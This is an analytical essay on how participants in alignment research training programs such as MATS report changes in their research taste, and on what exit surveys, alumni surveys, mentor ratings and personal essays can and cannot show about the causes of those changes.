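# What alignment researchers report changed their research judgment

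## What research judgment is and what counts as a report that it changed

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to detect when they do not. Some of it is experimental, such as measuring how often a language model acts to please its overseers, and some is mathematical, such as explaining what a neural network computes.

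Research judgment is skill at choosing which question to pursue, which hypothesis to take seriously, which test to run, and when to stop. People in the field usually call it research taste. It is harder to acquire than research methods, which newcomers can learn from papers and courses. Training programs ask participants whether their judgment improved and what helped, and use the answers to evaluate themselves. Some former participants also write about this unprompted.

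### How newcomers learn the work

Much of the testimony comes from MATS, a program that pairs people entering the field with senior researchers. The name originally stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) said that more than 500 researchers had taken part since late 2021, working with more than 100 mentors from AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. MATS calls its trainees "scholars" in older documents and "fellows" in newer ones; "participants" here covers both.

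A MATS participant works on a research project for about three months. The main phase ran for eight weeks in summer 2023 and ten weeks the following winter. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page gives the current range as ten to twelve weeks, and the cohort announced for January to April 2027 will run for twelve. Mentors meet participants for at least an hour a week and answer messages in between. Midway through, participants traditionally submit a research plan. In the 2023 programs, this had to include a theory of change, an explanation of how the research would lead to a better outcome. Participants present their results at the end. About three quarters then stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, during which they work more independently.

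Mentors differ a lot in how much they leave to the participant. In the summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of participants had full control over their research direction, another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between. Someone who is assigned a project gets practice at designing tests and reading results, but hardly any at choosing a question. Teams also differ in how long they spend choosing a project. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, an essay by a participant in the January to March 2026 cohort, describes a team that explored ideas for about five of its twelve weeks before settling on one. The author's impression was that most teams allowed two weeks at most.

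Most participants also have a research manager, a MATS staff member who meets with them regularly to discuss planning and progress. The role grew out of a trial in autumn 2023 with participants mentored by Ethan Perez. Each week a staff member asked them how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, then summarized the replies in a report for him. Before the trial, MATS offered optional coaching and kept it confidential from mentors.

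Participants also share an office, meals and often housing with each other, mostly in Berkeley, California, and otherwise in London. Each participant therefore gets a mentor, a manager, a cohort and several hundred hours of practice at the same time. This combination is probably good for the participant, but it makes it harder to tell later which of the four changed their research judgment.

### The choices that make up research judgment

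MATS looks for three qualities in researchers and tries to develop them: depth (technical skill in a specialty), breadth (knowledge of the field) and taste. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the summer 2023 program, defined taste in their retrospective as "good judgment about research direction and strategy". It covers decisions about what first steps to take, what assumptions to question, what new hypotheses to consider and when to abandon a line of research. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the last three but replaces first steps with the choice of questions and sub-questions. It also adds how to measure progress, present findings and balance risks, such as the risk that safety research makes AI systems more capable.

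Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) describes taste more narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Someone who picks an excellent problem and then misreads every result still has good taste by that definition, but has a serious weakness in it by the MATS definition. Two people who both say that their taste improved may therefore mean different things.

An ambiguous first experiment illustrates the wider definition. Suppose a participant with two months left suspects that a language model refuses harmful requests more often when the wording suggests a test. She writes 80 requests, half worded like test items and half like ordinary messages. The model refuses 31 of the 40 test-like requests and 26 of the 40 ordinary ones. The gap is in the direction she expected, but if the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either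 direction, about one time in four.

A worse researcher might treat the gap as a finding and spend three weeks repeating the experiment on six more models, or might drop the idea at once because the first result was not decisive, even though 80 requests could hardly have settled the question. A better researcher reads the replies first. She sees that her test-like requests are also longer and more formal, and that either difference could explain the gap. So she spends two days on a version that holds length and tone fixed, with 200 requests of each kind, enough to distinguish a true gap of twelve points from chance in most runs. Before running it, she writes down the result that would make her drop the idea.

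Good judgment means choosing well given what the person could have known at the time, so the outcome alone doesn't show who judged better. The hasty researcher may turn out to be right about the model, and the careful one may lose two days on an idea that was never going to work. It takes many choices to tell skill from luck, and a three-month project contains few large ones. Researchers may also not notice their own weaknesses. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, writes in *My Research Process*, "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside." The researcher who scaled up too early could finish the program believing that she had learned to be decisive.

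### Three claims inside one answer

Statements about what made someone a better researcher tend to mix three claims that each need different evidence: "I valued this", "my judgment improved" and "this caused the improvement".

In an exit survey at the end of a program, a participant might write, "Weekly feedback from my mentor was the best part of the program. It completely changed how I think about research." This is good evidence that the participant valued the feedback, since people are a fairly good source on what they valued. It is much weaker evidence that the participant's judgment improved. Thinking can change without getting better, and "how I think about research" could refer to confidence, knowledge of the field or a new opinion about which topics matter. Yet the program's staff could fairly easily summarize many such replies as "participants report that mentor feedback improved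 their research judgment", which turns statements of appreciation into a causal claim without any new evidence. Someone designing another program could then conclude that more feedback produces better researchers.

To support the claim of improvement, one would want research decisions from before and after the program, compared by a judge who did not know which were which. The claim that the weekly feedback caused the improvement also depends on how the same person would have changed over the same three months without it. That person would still have been doing research all day among other researchers, and might have improved just as much. Psychologists have separately studied whether people can observe the causes of change in their own thinking.

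Real replies have the same gaps. One participant in the winter 2023-24 program told Rocket and colleagues that a mentor's advice about research directions was "consistently good" and that working alone would have led to far less valuable research. Taken at face value, this means the project was better because the mentor helped choose it. It doesn't show that the participant would choose better without a mentor next time, which is hard to tell while the mentor is still advising.

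Being corrected does not always keep a researcher from repeating a mistake. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* describes how the team presented its experiments to its mentors every Thursday. The author sometimes learned then that a full day had gone into something "doomed from the start", and calls the experience very educational. Even so, the author made some mistakes in setting up experiments more than once, each time sure that it would not happen again, and mildly regrets not having kept a log of them.

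How much people value an experience can also differ from how much it improved their judgment. A miserable project that fails after two months may teach a person a great deal about when to stop. MATS told its applicants that participants gave a recent program an average of 9.4 out of 10, but they were rating an experience that included housing, meals, new friends and better job prospects. Their judgment could have improved a lot or not at all. Some people who are sure they benefited decline to name a cause, which is possibly more accurate than naming one. One former participant, asked in 2024 about the value of MATS, said that the main gain was a better picture of the field, and described it as "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people".

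### Who speaks and who publishes

What a statement can support also depends on who chose to make it and who chose to print it.

Exit surveys reach the widest range of people. In winter 2023-24, 56 of the 63 MATS participants completed the final survey (one question shows 61 respondents), so the answers do not come only from enthusiasts. MATS staff wrote the questions, chose which comments to print and published the results, and both of their retrospectives end by inviting donations. This affects which questions get asked, but it is no reason to distrust the figures, and the staff did print complaints about mentors who were too distant. On some questions, participants rate how much MATS improved an ability, so the wording already treats MATS as the cause and they report only the amount. They also answer just after finishing a project, when they have had little chance to find out whether they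 now choose projects better.

Alumni surveys allow more time for that, but they miss the people who don't reply. For its *Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), MATS heard from 72 former participants, 46% of those in its first four programs. The rest may have been busy or may have left the field. MATS also asked whether the program had harmed any of the outcomes people reported, and it published the answers, including one from a person who called the experience "slightly negative" overall. A later survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS's unsigned analysis of it, *Where Do MATS Alumni Go?* (2026), warns that the respondents were heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni, and that their views of what MATS caused are subjective and "not a controlled estimate". Both surveys dealt mostly with jobs, publications and contacts. Good judgment and a reference from a well-known mentor both help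 with all of these.

Mentors' ratings, which MATS collects and publishes, are the only kind of evidence here in which someone other than the participant assesses the participant's judgment. In 2023, MATS asked mentors to rate how well each participant could steer a research direction independently, on a ten-point scale where ten meant fit to lead a team. A single rating describes ability at one moment, so it cannot show a change. Rocket and colleagues also caution that mentors apply their own standards and that not every mentor answered. A MATS mentor who commented on their retrospective had given sevens and eights to people who seemed exciting, and "felt bad giving people 9s or 10s" without an obvious justification. Another mentor might give an eight to someone who impressed them much less. Mentors are also rating people they selected and taught, often on projects the mentors themselves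 proposed.

People write and publish retrospective essays on their own, usually without being asked, and the 2026 essay states that MATS does not endorse it. Essays can give a sequence of events and details that a survey box rarely has room for. In the 2026 essay, the author reports avoiding two dead ends because casual conversation over dinner revealed that other people were already pursuing the same ideas. This causal claim is fairly believable because the essay says what the author learned, from whom and which decision it affected. But the other participants supplied news about unpublished work, which improved two decisions without necessarily improving the author's skill at making them. Essays also come from people who want to write them, and a participant who left disappointed has less reason to advise the next cohort.

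Testimonials are the most heavily selected reports, because a program or mentor picks both the speaker and the passage. MATS prints short ones on its alumni page next to accounts of successful careers. Turner and Cloud, who mentor a MATS team together, publish several on the page where they invite people to apply to work with them. In one, a former participant says that their thinking about how research leads to impact matured, credits this largely to discussions with Cloud, and doubts that applicants would grow as much elsewhere. The last claim amounts to a comparison with programs and jobs that the speaker mostly did not try.

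Participants also have practical reasons to speak generously of their mentors. A mentor's endorsement counts toward a place in the extension, and a mentor's reference can matter a lot to someone without a publication record. Rocket and colleagues observed that participants sometimes hide problems from mentors for this reason, which is partly why MATS at first kept its coaching confidential. The same concern probably affects what people say about a mentor under their own name.

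## The MATS exit survey of summer 2023

At the end of its summer 2023 program, MATS asked participants how much of the program's value had come from their mentor and how much their research taste had improved. Rocket and colleagues published the averages with a selection of comments. The comments are more useful than the averages because several describe a particular experience and what it changed.

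Mentors admitted 69 of 461 applicants to a month of remote study. Nine did not continue, mostly because two mentors made a further cut, which they had announced in advance. The other 60 took part under 15 mentors from July 10 to September 1, 50 in person and ten remotely. The exit survey therefore did not include people whom a mentor turned down after the month of remote study.

MATS measured some things at both the start and end of the eight weeks, including knowledge of the field and the number of professional contacts. It asked about technical skill and research taste only at the end. Rocket and colleagues do not say how many people answered the questions behind their main results. At least one participant probably skipped a question, because one of those results is 61%, and no whole number of people out of 60 rounds to that figure. Optional questions drew far fewer answers, and only 17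 participants compared MATS with the summer they would otherwise have had. All 17 thought they would have spent it less usefully, but people who fill in an optional form about a program are probably keener on it than the rest.

### How participants divided the credit

Of those who answered, 61% said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. The other 39% credited their mentor with less than half, even though participants rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average. Rocket and colleagues explain this apparent mismatch by saying that some participants highly valued the cohort and the wider research community in Berkeley.

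This is plausible because the mentor's share depends on how much else a participant got from the program. Suppose two participants have the same mentor, and each values his help as much as ten weeks of working alone. One works remotely and gets little else from the program, worth perhaps two weeks. The other works in the Berkeley office and gets another 30 weeks' worth from peers, seminars and new contacts. The mentor's share is 83% for the remote participant and 25% for the one in Berkeley, but both could fairly rate him at eight.

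Shares must also add up to 100%, even though the contributions may not be separable. If a mentor's objection sends a participant to a colleague who knows how to fix the problem, the project needed both people, and each could claim all the credit. MATS avoided this in a later survey by asking alumni to rate each part of the program separately. In that survey, 72% called mentorship a significant part of the value or the most valuable part, and 82% said the same of their peers.

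The question was also about value in general. A mentor who introduces a participant to a future employer provides a lot of value without affecting how the participant chooses experiments. So the 61% figure doesn't show how much of any improvement in judgment came from mentors.

### What the comments describe

Rocket and colleagues printed seven comments about mentors, each beside the share of value that its writer credited to the mentor. The participant who gave the highest share, 90%, attributed nearly all of the effect to talking with the mentor about the research and "noticing slight misconceptions about various things". Someone who slightly misunderstands what a measurement captures may keep choosing the wrong experiments until another person notices. But a correction can improve one project without improving the researcher. If a mentor points out duplicates in a dataset, the researcher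 can fix the current experiment, but hearing that they tend to trust datasets without looking at them would also help with the next one. It is unclear from the comment which kind of correction the mentor made.

About half of the participants had a mentor who discussed only the high-level details of their project, while the other half had one who also discussed the implementation. Mentors who look at the implementation probably catch more of these small errors.

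The participant who gave 70% said their mentor was good at "imparting a lot of his thought processes for thinking about research", and expected that they would have worked on "far less promising stuff" without the mentor's research taste as a guide. If the participant retained these thought processes, they could use them on any later project. But the choice of a more promising project may reflect only the mentor's judgment, and nobody carried out the project it is being compared with.

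*My MATS Summer 2023 Experience*, a longer account from the same summer, gives some idea of how a mentor's way of thinking gets passed on. It is by a former machine learning engineer on Ethan Perez's team who presented slides to Perez every week. One lesson, which the author could later apply without Perez, was to do the smallest thing that would change one's beliefs the most. For example, Perez suggested putting a few worked examples into a language model's prompt as a stand-in for fine-tuning (training the model further), because prompting is much faster and gives an early clue about whether the training would work.

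By the end, the author also had "a distilled model of Ethan's feedback in my head" and could tell from it what kind of experiments Perez was looking for. The value of this is harder to assess, because people can learn to predict what a mentor will approve of without getting better at research, especially if the mentor has blind spots or the mentee's next job involves different questions. Writing down a guess before each meeting would at least be an easy way to check whether the author could predict the feedback. The author stayed on until about March 2024, so the essay covers roughly nine months, while the exit survey covered eight weeks.

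The participant who gave their mentor the least credit, 10%, mentioned "interesting ideas/objections I would not have come up with". Hearing an objection that one missed is about as close to a lesson in judgment as anything in these comments. The participant who gave 20% had a mentor who mostly listened and didn't intervene, but who introduced the team to a few people, reviewed their paper and arranged an outside review. That team presumably made most of its own decisions, and may have had more practice at judgment than a team with a more active mentor. A participant who gave 50% praised the mentor's advice on direction, along with access to models, a large computing budget and useful introductions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to which participants learned the most about choosing research.

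Two of the seven comments are almost identical. Both begin "From advanced linear algebra to general research direction and infohazard concerns" (an infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread) and go on to call the mentor amazing for "our research". The wording differs only in that one has "our mentor" and the other "my mentor", in square brackets that mark an editor's substitution. One comment appears beside 65% and the other beside 40%. Two teammates may have agreed on a comment and then given different percentages, or someone at MATS may have pasted the same comment twice. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, a copy of the retrospective on another forum, has the same pair, so it doesn't show which happened. If the comments came from teammates, they differed by 25 points on how much credit the same mentor deserved, which would be a reason not to put much weight on any single percentage.

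Participants mentioned peers mainly in their answers about research taste. One wrote that people in the program spent all day talking to each other about their research, and quickly heard whether an approach would succeed, what else to read and whether an idea seemed important. The participant called this a big improvement to research iteration, "perhaps by a factor of 3". That is a guess about how fast people tried and revised ideas, and some of the speed presumably disappeared when the cohort left the office. The feedback was also mostly prediction, since nobody had yet run the experiment that would show whether the approach worked. Quick opinions train judgment if they are usually right, but newcomers who share a mistaken assumption would pass it on just as quickly.

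The line between mentor and peer was not always clear either. *My MATS Summer 2023 Experience* describes how its author learned from Miles Turpin what kind of alignment research other researchers found interesting and impactful. Turpin worked with the author on the project and mentored the team. A participant asked to estimate "the mentor's" share could reasonably count him or leave him out.

Some participants credited the research work itself. One wrote that doing real research removed the need to guess which skills mattered, because the skills it required were the ones that improved. That comment was about technical skills, as was one from a participant who had gained "a better idea of what questions to ask, standards of proof, etc." Choosing questions and setting standards of proof are part of research judgment, so the survey's division between technical skill and taste did not quite match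 how people experienced learning them.

### The two questions about taste

MATS asked participants two questions about research taste, each on a scale from 1 (no change) to 10. The first was how much they felt that MATS had "improved your ability to independently iterate on research direction", where 10 meant a significant increase. The average was 6.9 (7.0 in the retrospective's summary). The second was how much they had improved their "ability to develop a theory of change for your research during MATS", where 10 meant having a substantially more developed model. The average was 5.9.

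For both questions, participants rated their improvement directly, without a starting measurement. They had to remember how well they used to choose a direction, compare that with the present and turn the difference into a number. An answer of eight could come from someone who went from weak to average or from someone who went from strong to excellent. Mentors gave ratings only once, so their ratings don't provide a starting point either.

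The difference between 6.9 and 5.9 also doesn't show that participants improved more at directing a project than at explaining its purpose. The question about research direction names MATS as the cause, while the one about theories of change asks only what improved during the program. The top of the theory-of-change scale describes having a better theory, not being better at developing one. Everyone had to write down a theory of change halfway through, so most people probably left with a more developed one than they brought.

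Neither scale let anyone report getting worse. MATS's measure of knowledge of major research agendas did, because participants rated themselves at the start of the eight weeks and again at the end. The average rose by 1.75 points on a ten-point scale, but two people's ratings fell by a point. Rocket and colleagues suggested that these two had rated themselves inconsistently or had discovered how much they didn't know. A former participant replied that the two people's understanding might really have declined, since MATS had led the commenter to focus on a few areas and read less widely. Research taste could also decline, for example if someone picked up a mentor's dislikes without learning the reasons for them.

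Data from a productivity coach give some idea of what a starting measurement adds. For *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*, Bye (2020) asked clients how many extra productive hours they had gained over the past month because of coaching. The 57 who answered gave an average of 25 hours, with answers from 0 to 100. For 24 clients, Bye could also subtract the hours they had reported before coaching from the hours they reported afterwards. These differences averaged 28 hours but ranged from a loss of 40 to a gain of 130. The similar averages give some support to asking directly, but the direct question missed the losses, and people probably remember their working hours better than the quality of their past research decisions. Bye also had no comparable group without coaching, so neither average shows what the coaching caused.

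MATS asked participants to rate how much their technical skill had improved compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, and the average was 7.2 out of 10. It did not ask for this comparison for research taste, although half of the participants said they might have done independent research that summer without MATS, which would also have given them practice at choosing directions.

The comments on these questions also describe different kinds of change. One participant mostly gained the confidence to propose hypotheses, having previously assumed that any question worth asking about a paper had already been answered. That confidence could lead to better research or just to more proposals. Another reported getting better at "being skeptical of my own models & hypotheses" and at finding the most efficient way to disprove them. This is the clearest claim of improved judgment in the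 survey, but the participant did not say what caused the improvement. On theories of change, one person had become more critical about whether the work "fixes anything", and another had become more realistic after more practice at assessing research agendas.

One MATS staff member and seven alumni also graded the research plans that participants submitted midway, and the average grade was 74 out of 100. Participants tended to lose the most points on the theory of change and on the threat model, which is the account of how AI could cause harm. A second plan at the end, graded the same way, would have shown whether they improved. The grades understate what some participants could do, because some neglected the plan when they didn't need it, and some mentors told participants to prioritize their research.

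### Coaching as another source of credit

Participants could also meet with coaches through a service then called Scholar Support. MATS had introduced it the previous winter to help with research strategy and getting unstuck, according to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*. By summer 2023 it had five coaches, who helped people choose between research directions, finish projects, plan careers and work with their mentors.

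*Air-gapping evaluation and support* makes the general case for keeping such coaching confidential from mentors, because evaluators need to find a person's flaws, while supporters need to hear about them to help. A participant might therefore have told a coach about a failing project before telling a mentor.

Forty-nine of the 60 participants met with a coach at least once, for 160 hours in total. Ten people accounted for half of those hours, and the other 39 averaged about two hours each. In written feedback from 28 participants, the most common benefits were career advice (28%) and help with prioritizing tasks (25%). Prioritizing is close to research judgment if it means deciding which experiment to run next, but less so if it means scheduling routine tasks like email. *My MATS Summer 2023 Experience* describes learning to ask, after setting a Friday deadline for a draft, whether it would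 be surprising to have no draft on Saturday. It usually wouldn't have been, and asking helped the author find what needed attention first. This habit is useful for research, though it has more to do with planning than with choosing a direction.

MATS also asked people to estimate what coaching was worth, using two questions from Bye's review. They reported gaining an average of 22 productive hours, with a median of eight. The total was 658 hours, so about 30 people answered. They said an equally valuable grant would have been $3,705 on average, with a median of $750. One participant answered $40,000, confirmed it was not a typo, and listed project selection among the benefits. If about 30 people answered this question too, the average without that person would be roughly $2,450.

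The wording of the question probably matters a lot. Bye's clients valued four sessions at an average of $6,857 when the alternative was a grant, but at $774 when she asked what they would have paid themselves. Fewer people answered the second question, which may explain some of the difference, but the gap is still large for two valuations of the same service. MATS reported only the grant version.

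When asked how much of this value their mentor could have provided with enough time, 35% of respondents said little or none, 50% said some and 15% said nearly all. Rocket and colleagues took this as support for hiring specialist coaches. But nearly two thirds thought their mentor could have provided at least some of the value, so whom they credited may have depended partly on who had time to help them.

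### Why some participants credited mentors less

Rocket and colleagues then looked for survey answers that correlated with the share of credit, controlling for how highly participants rated their mentors. They found that participants who credited their mentor less tended to report more progress on theories of change and more productive hours gained from coaching. They concluded that coaching, and other parts of the program meant to encourage thinking about theories of change, were important sources of value besides mentors.

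For coaching, this could well be right. If coaching helps someone a lot, the mentor's share of the total falls even when the mentor is excellent. But a busy mentor could produce the same pattern. When MATS asked whether mentors would give more support time on request, 55% of respondents said probably or definitely not. Participants who could not get more time may have taken their problems to a coach instead, and so credited the mentor less and the coach more. Controlling for mentor ratings would not rule this out, since people can think highly of a mentor they seldom see. MATS had data on both coaching sessions and mentor time, so it could have checked whether participants with less mentor time used more coaching.

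The result for theories of change has a similar alternative explanation. Participants who choose their own project have to work out why it matters, while those who take a mentor's project can borrow the mentor's reasons. Those who choose might make more progress on theories of change and give the mentor less credit, even if workshops and coaches didn't help. Mentors who told participants to neglect the research plan could have strengthened the pattern, because their participants had less practice writing a theory of change and spent more of the summer on work with the mentor.

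Rocket and colleagues also found that participants who credited their mentor more were more likely to say they would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization. They inferred that people who already had connections in the field gained less from the Berkeley community. The inference is reasonable, but it mostly concerns the value of contacts. Alternatively, these participants may have been more experienced, and mentors may have found them easier to help or given them more attention.

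Participants who credited their mentor more were also more likely to say that their publication record had been a career obstacle at the start but no longer was. The retrospective interprets this to mean that mentors were especially valuable to people who succeeded in publishing during the program. However, 25 of the 60 participants went on to the extension, where MATS expected them to write up their projects after the survey, usually as their first publications. Some of those who no longer saw an obstacle may therefore only have expected to publish soon. There also can't have been many people who no longer saw an obstacle, since 75% of participants still listed their publication record as one at the end. Even an actual publication would be weak evidence of better judgment. One commenter on the retrospective pointed out that a participant can produce great output from a mentor's ready-made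 projects without learning to form new ideas or choose between directions. Earlier in the discussion, a MATS team member had written that some mentors deliberately play down output and encourage participants to change direction often to develop better taste.

All of these patterns come from the same people describing themselves, mostly at the same time. Someone who believes that people learn from their surroundings may give a mentor less credit and a coach more, whatever happened. An enthusiastic participant may rate every kind of improvement highly. With only 30 respondents, two unrelated answers would show a correlation stronger than 0.36, positive or negative, about one time in 20. Rocket and colleagues did not publish how strong these associations were or how many others they tested, so some could easily be due to chance.

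## MATS before-and-after ratings and later alumni surveys

In summer 2023, MATS asked participants only at the end of the program how much their research taste had improved. In the next program, from January to March 2024, participants rated their taste at the start and again at the end. The two ratings could show a decline as well as an improvement, and participants didn't have to remember how well they used to choose a research direction.

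### The taste scale and the average gain

MATS asked the 63 participants, "How well can you independently iterate on research direction?" It gave designing and updating proposals, noticing confusion and correcting course as examples. Rocket and colleagues printed the question in their retrospective, along with descriptions of five of the ten points:

| Rating | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lot of guidance on research direction |
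| 3 | Is not often confident, without help, about when to drop a direction for another |
| 5 | Can tell when they are stuck, but can't necessarily find a direction that will work |
| 8 | Can typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently |
| 10 | Could lead a research team |

The average rating rose by 1.35 points over the program. That is 45% of the three-point difference between a 5 (knowing that one is stuck) and an 8 (usually finding a good direction alone).

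Individual participants may have changed by very different amounts. The average gain would also be 1.35 if 45 out of every 100 had gone from 5 to 8 and the rest had not changed. We therefore can't tell from the average alone whether the program helped everyone a little or helped nearly half of them a lot and the rest not at all.

The descriptions make the scale more informative than the previous summer's, but some of them measure other things along with taste. The description of 3 is about confidence, so a participant who becomes surer about when to quit can move up the scale while still quitting the wrong projects. Leading a team also takes skill at managing people. Participants can know that they "typically" find fruitful directions only if they have tried several times without help, which is hard to do in ten weeks with a mentor. That winter, mentors most commonly helped shape the project,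 and some assigned a topic or offered a list. Rocket and colleagues also suspected that participants had concentrated on publishable projects more than the summer cohort, who had changed direction more often. A participant who went from 5 to 8 may therefore have been predicting how the next few projects would go.

Participants also rated themselves higher on knowledge of the field (by 1.93 points), technical skill (1.53) and theory of change (1.25). These figures are weak evidence that people pick up knowledge faster than judgment, because a point means something different on each scale. On the technical scale, for example, 5 meant average for a researcher in the same area, so a participant who spent the winter among excellent programmers might lower that rating without having lost any skill.

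Some ratings fell. Rocket and colleagues repeated their two explanations from the summer, that people judge themselves differently from day to day and that participants realized they had understood less than they thought. They offered these explanations for technical skill and knowledge of the field, but both could apply to taste. Day-to-day variation should roughly cancel out in an average. If participants became stricter with themselves (a form of "response shift" in psychology), the average gain would be too small. But people who have just finished a program they enjoyed may overstate how much they learned, which would make the average gain too large.

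The program also did not necessarily cause the 1.35-point gain. When asked what they would have done that winter without MATS, 24% of participants said independent alignment research with no mentor, and another 13% said the same but with a mentor. Nobody collected the same two ratings from people who spent the winter doing independent research. One mentor thought that becoming a good researcher was partly "about putting in a bunch of hours", including hours on projects that fail. If so, any arrangement that let people do research full-time would have produced part of the gain. The mentors' ratings can't be used to check this, because MATS collected them only once.

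At the end of the program, MATS also asked participants what obstacles they still faced to a successful career in AI safety. One person wrote "Research taste" under other obstacles. Others may have felt the same but not thought to write it in.

### What participants valued most

Of the 61 people who answered, about 23 (38%) said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program, and about 19 (half of the rest) chose their peers. A few different answers would have reversed that order. Fifteen people did not call any part the most valuable, which leaves about four for everything else. The 15 may have thought that several parts mattered equally, or that they couldn't separate them.

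As in the summer survey, the question was about value in general. The median participant said the office had provided a significant portion of the value, the same answer as for mentorship. The office was a converted inn with a library and places to talk, and it probably helped people meet and concentrate. Its rating is little reason to think it taught them to choose better research questions, and the same caution applies to the rating for mentorship.

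The part of MATS most directly about choosing research was not very popular. The program ran seven weekly discussions of disagreements that affect what safety researchers should work on, including one on how to prioritize research. The median participant went to four and called the discussions a small portion of the program's value. More than half would have preferred fewer. One person found them too basic, and another said they took about half a day with the reading, which was hard to spare as deadlines approached. None of this shows whether the discussions made anyone better at setting priorities.

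The comments on mentors show why participants gave high and low ratings. One participant, who got little or no value from the mentor, said that the mentor knew the project only in outline. The participant called this "great for intellectual freedom and exploration" but would have liked more involvement. Another participant, a research manager and conversations with the cohort provided enough mentorship. Someone who got a small portion of value worked remotely, met the mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week toward the end, and mostly gave updates. A third had two mentors. One wanted the participant to write code without asking about the larger purpose, which the participant realized too late. The other left the direction so open that the participant was mostly alone.

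The participants who called mentorship the most valuable part had mentors who were around much more. One mentor read the participant's updates daily, sent new ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. Another set an ambitious agenda but kept encouraging the team to push it forward and contribute their own ideas. The participant whose mentor gave consistently good advice on directions also praised the mentor's collaborator for teaching a lot of software engineering quickly.

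Differences in how much time mentors gave probably explain much of this contrast. Mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each participant and an average of three, so some participants must have received far more than two. In its 2024 survey of earlier cohorts, MATS also found that the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience.

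But as with the hands-off mentor in the summer survey, the mentors whom participants valued least may have given them the most practice at research judgment. That would be an advantage if people learn judgment mainly by making decisions and seeing what happens, rather than by watching an expert decide. One participant did describe something like watching an expert. They said their mentor had "incredible insight and research instinct" and found talking through different thought processes with him hugely valuable. This participant called mentorship a significant portion of the value, not the most valuable part.

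One of the earlier alumni made a stronger claim for this kind of learning in the 2024 survey, telling MATS that the most valuable thing had been "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". For example, their current understanding of the transformer, the design behind most language models, came from these contacts, and they still used it in their research. Most of this learning came from mentorship, but the alumnus thought contact with other experienced people served the same purpose. That could explain why participants with absent mentors sometimes did well if they could find someone else to learn from.

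### Research managers as an influence

Winter 2023-24 was also the first main program in which MATS offered most participants research managers instead of optional coaching. Of those who completed the final survey, 92% met with a research manager at least once. They rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9 out of 10 on average, though the median participant called it a small portion of the program's value.

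When asked two questions about how much research management had helped them, participants gave answers that are hard to reconcile. The median participant estimated that it had increased what they accomplished by 10%, and also that it had given them ten extra productive hours over the ten weeks. At 40 hours a week, 10% would be 40 hours. The averages also differ, at 14% (56 hours) and 21 hours. Rocket and colleagues describe the two questions as functionally similar. If both answers are right, managers mostly helped people spend their hours on better things, which is close to research judgment. It is at least as likely that people can't estimate such effects very accurately.

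Some comments describe help with research decisions. One manager encouraged a participant to think about theory of change and the reasons behind the project's direction. Another gave a participant room to question the choice of project and helped set up cloud computing. A third participant valued having an "orthogonal perspective" from someone other than the mentor and thought this sharpened the research process. Many of the other benefits were practical or personal. One participant realized while talking to a manager that they were almost constantly short of sleep, which could well have helped their research more than discussing strategy. An experienced researcher working alone saw little use for a manager beyond some ideas for the research plan.

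Managers also influenced participants indirectly, by telling mentors things that participants had not. Because a manager passed on doubts and dissatisfaction, one mentor could address them at the next meeting instead of noticing them much later or not at all. The participant in such a case may have noticed only that the mentor gave good advice, and credited the mentor. Another mentor said that the manager's reports helped to gauge how a participant felt about the project's direction. Asked how much this had improved their meetings, the mentor guessed that without the reports they would probably have settled on the same direction, but more slowly. This is one of the few statements in the survey about what would have happened to a research decision without a particular influence.

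How much a manager can teach about research depends a lot on the manager. MATS's job description, *Research Manager*, mentions giving feedback on papers, joining the research team in a supporting role and making sure the project has a solid plan. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a London manager describes a role further from the research. The mentor and participant meet for half an hour a week by default and discuss only the research, while the manager helps with everything else, such as career plans, conflicts, accountability and sleep. This manager does not enjoy doing research and prefers to be called a research coach.

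*About my Job* describes a more involved approach by another manager, who worked in London in 2025. This manager met participants for about half an hour a week and tried to challenge their plans, theories of change and conclusions. Pushing back took conscious effort, but the manager came to think that too much support and too little criticism early on could lead someone to run uninformative experiments. Deep technical knowledge often wasn't necessary, because a manager could ask about priorities and uncertainties without it. However, 40% of the winter 2023-24 mentors who worked with a manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. A manager may need a lot of expertise to judge the answer to a question like "What would you do if this experiment fails?"

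### The extension in 2024

After the winter program, 36 participants continued into an extension from April to July 2024, in London, in Berkeley or remotely. Their mentors generally had less contact with them, so the extension is a better test than the main program of whether people can choose research directions without help.

MATS collected 16 survey responses toward the end of the extension. About five months after the extension, staff surveyed and interviewed 18 participants, half of the group. Most described their research managers as very helpful, and more helpful than during the main program. MATS staff thought this was largely because mentors had stepped back. Participants said that managers had helped them set and prioritize directions, discuss technical ideas, develop as researchers and stay on schedule, and had given them emotional support. One participant credited his manager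 with helping him mature from what he called crackpot ideas to deeper understanding and solid results.

This is a more direct claim about research judgment than most participants made about managers in the winter survey. But a manager who does the same work will seem more important when mentors withdraw. MATS had also increased the number of managers in London to two and involved them more closely in projects, particularly conference papers. Participants may have valued managers more because they received better help, because they had fewer alternatives, or because they had got to know their managers over several months. *About my Job*, whose author mostly worked with people in a later extension, also says that managers have more scope to guide research at that stage. It calls this "pseudo-mentorship", which includes advice on whether a direction is feasible and which experiments to run.

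Some participants worked very independently and didn't need a manager's help, while some of the less experienced ones were unsure what they could ask for. Participants also wanted managers to be more proactive, so that nobody would be overlooked. How much managers helped therefore depended partly on whether a participant could recognize that a project was in trouble and ask for help, which already takes some research judgment.

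In one case, new participants built on an earlier participant's project without knowing that person, and MATS staff believed an early introduction would have saved them several weeks. A manager who keeps track of past projects can prevent such delays, but does so by giving participants information rather than by improving their research judgment. The dinner conversations that spared another participant two dead ends helped in much the same way.

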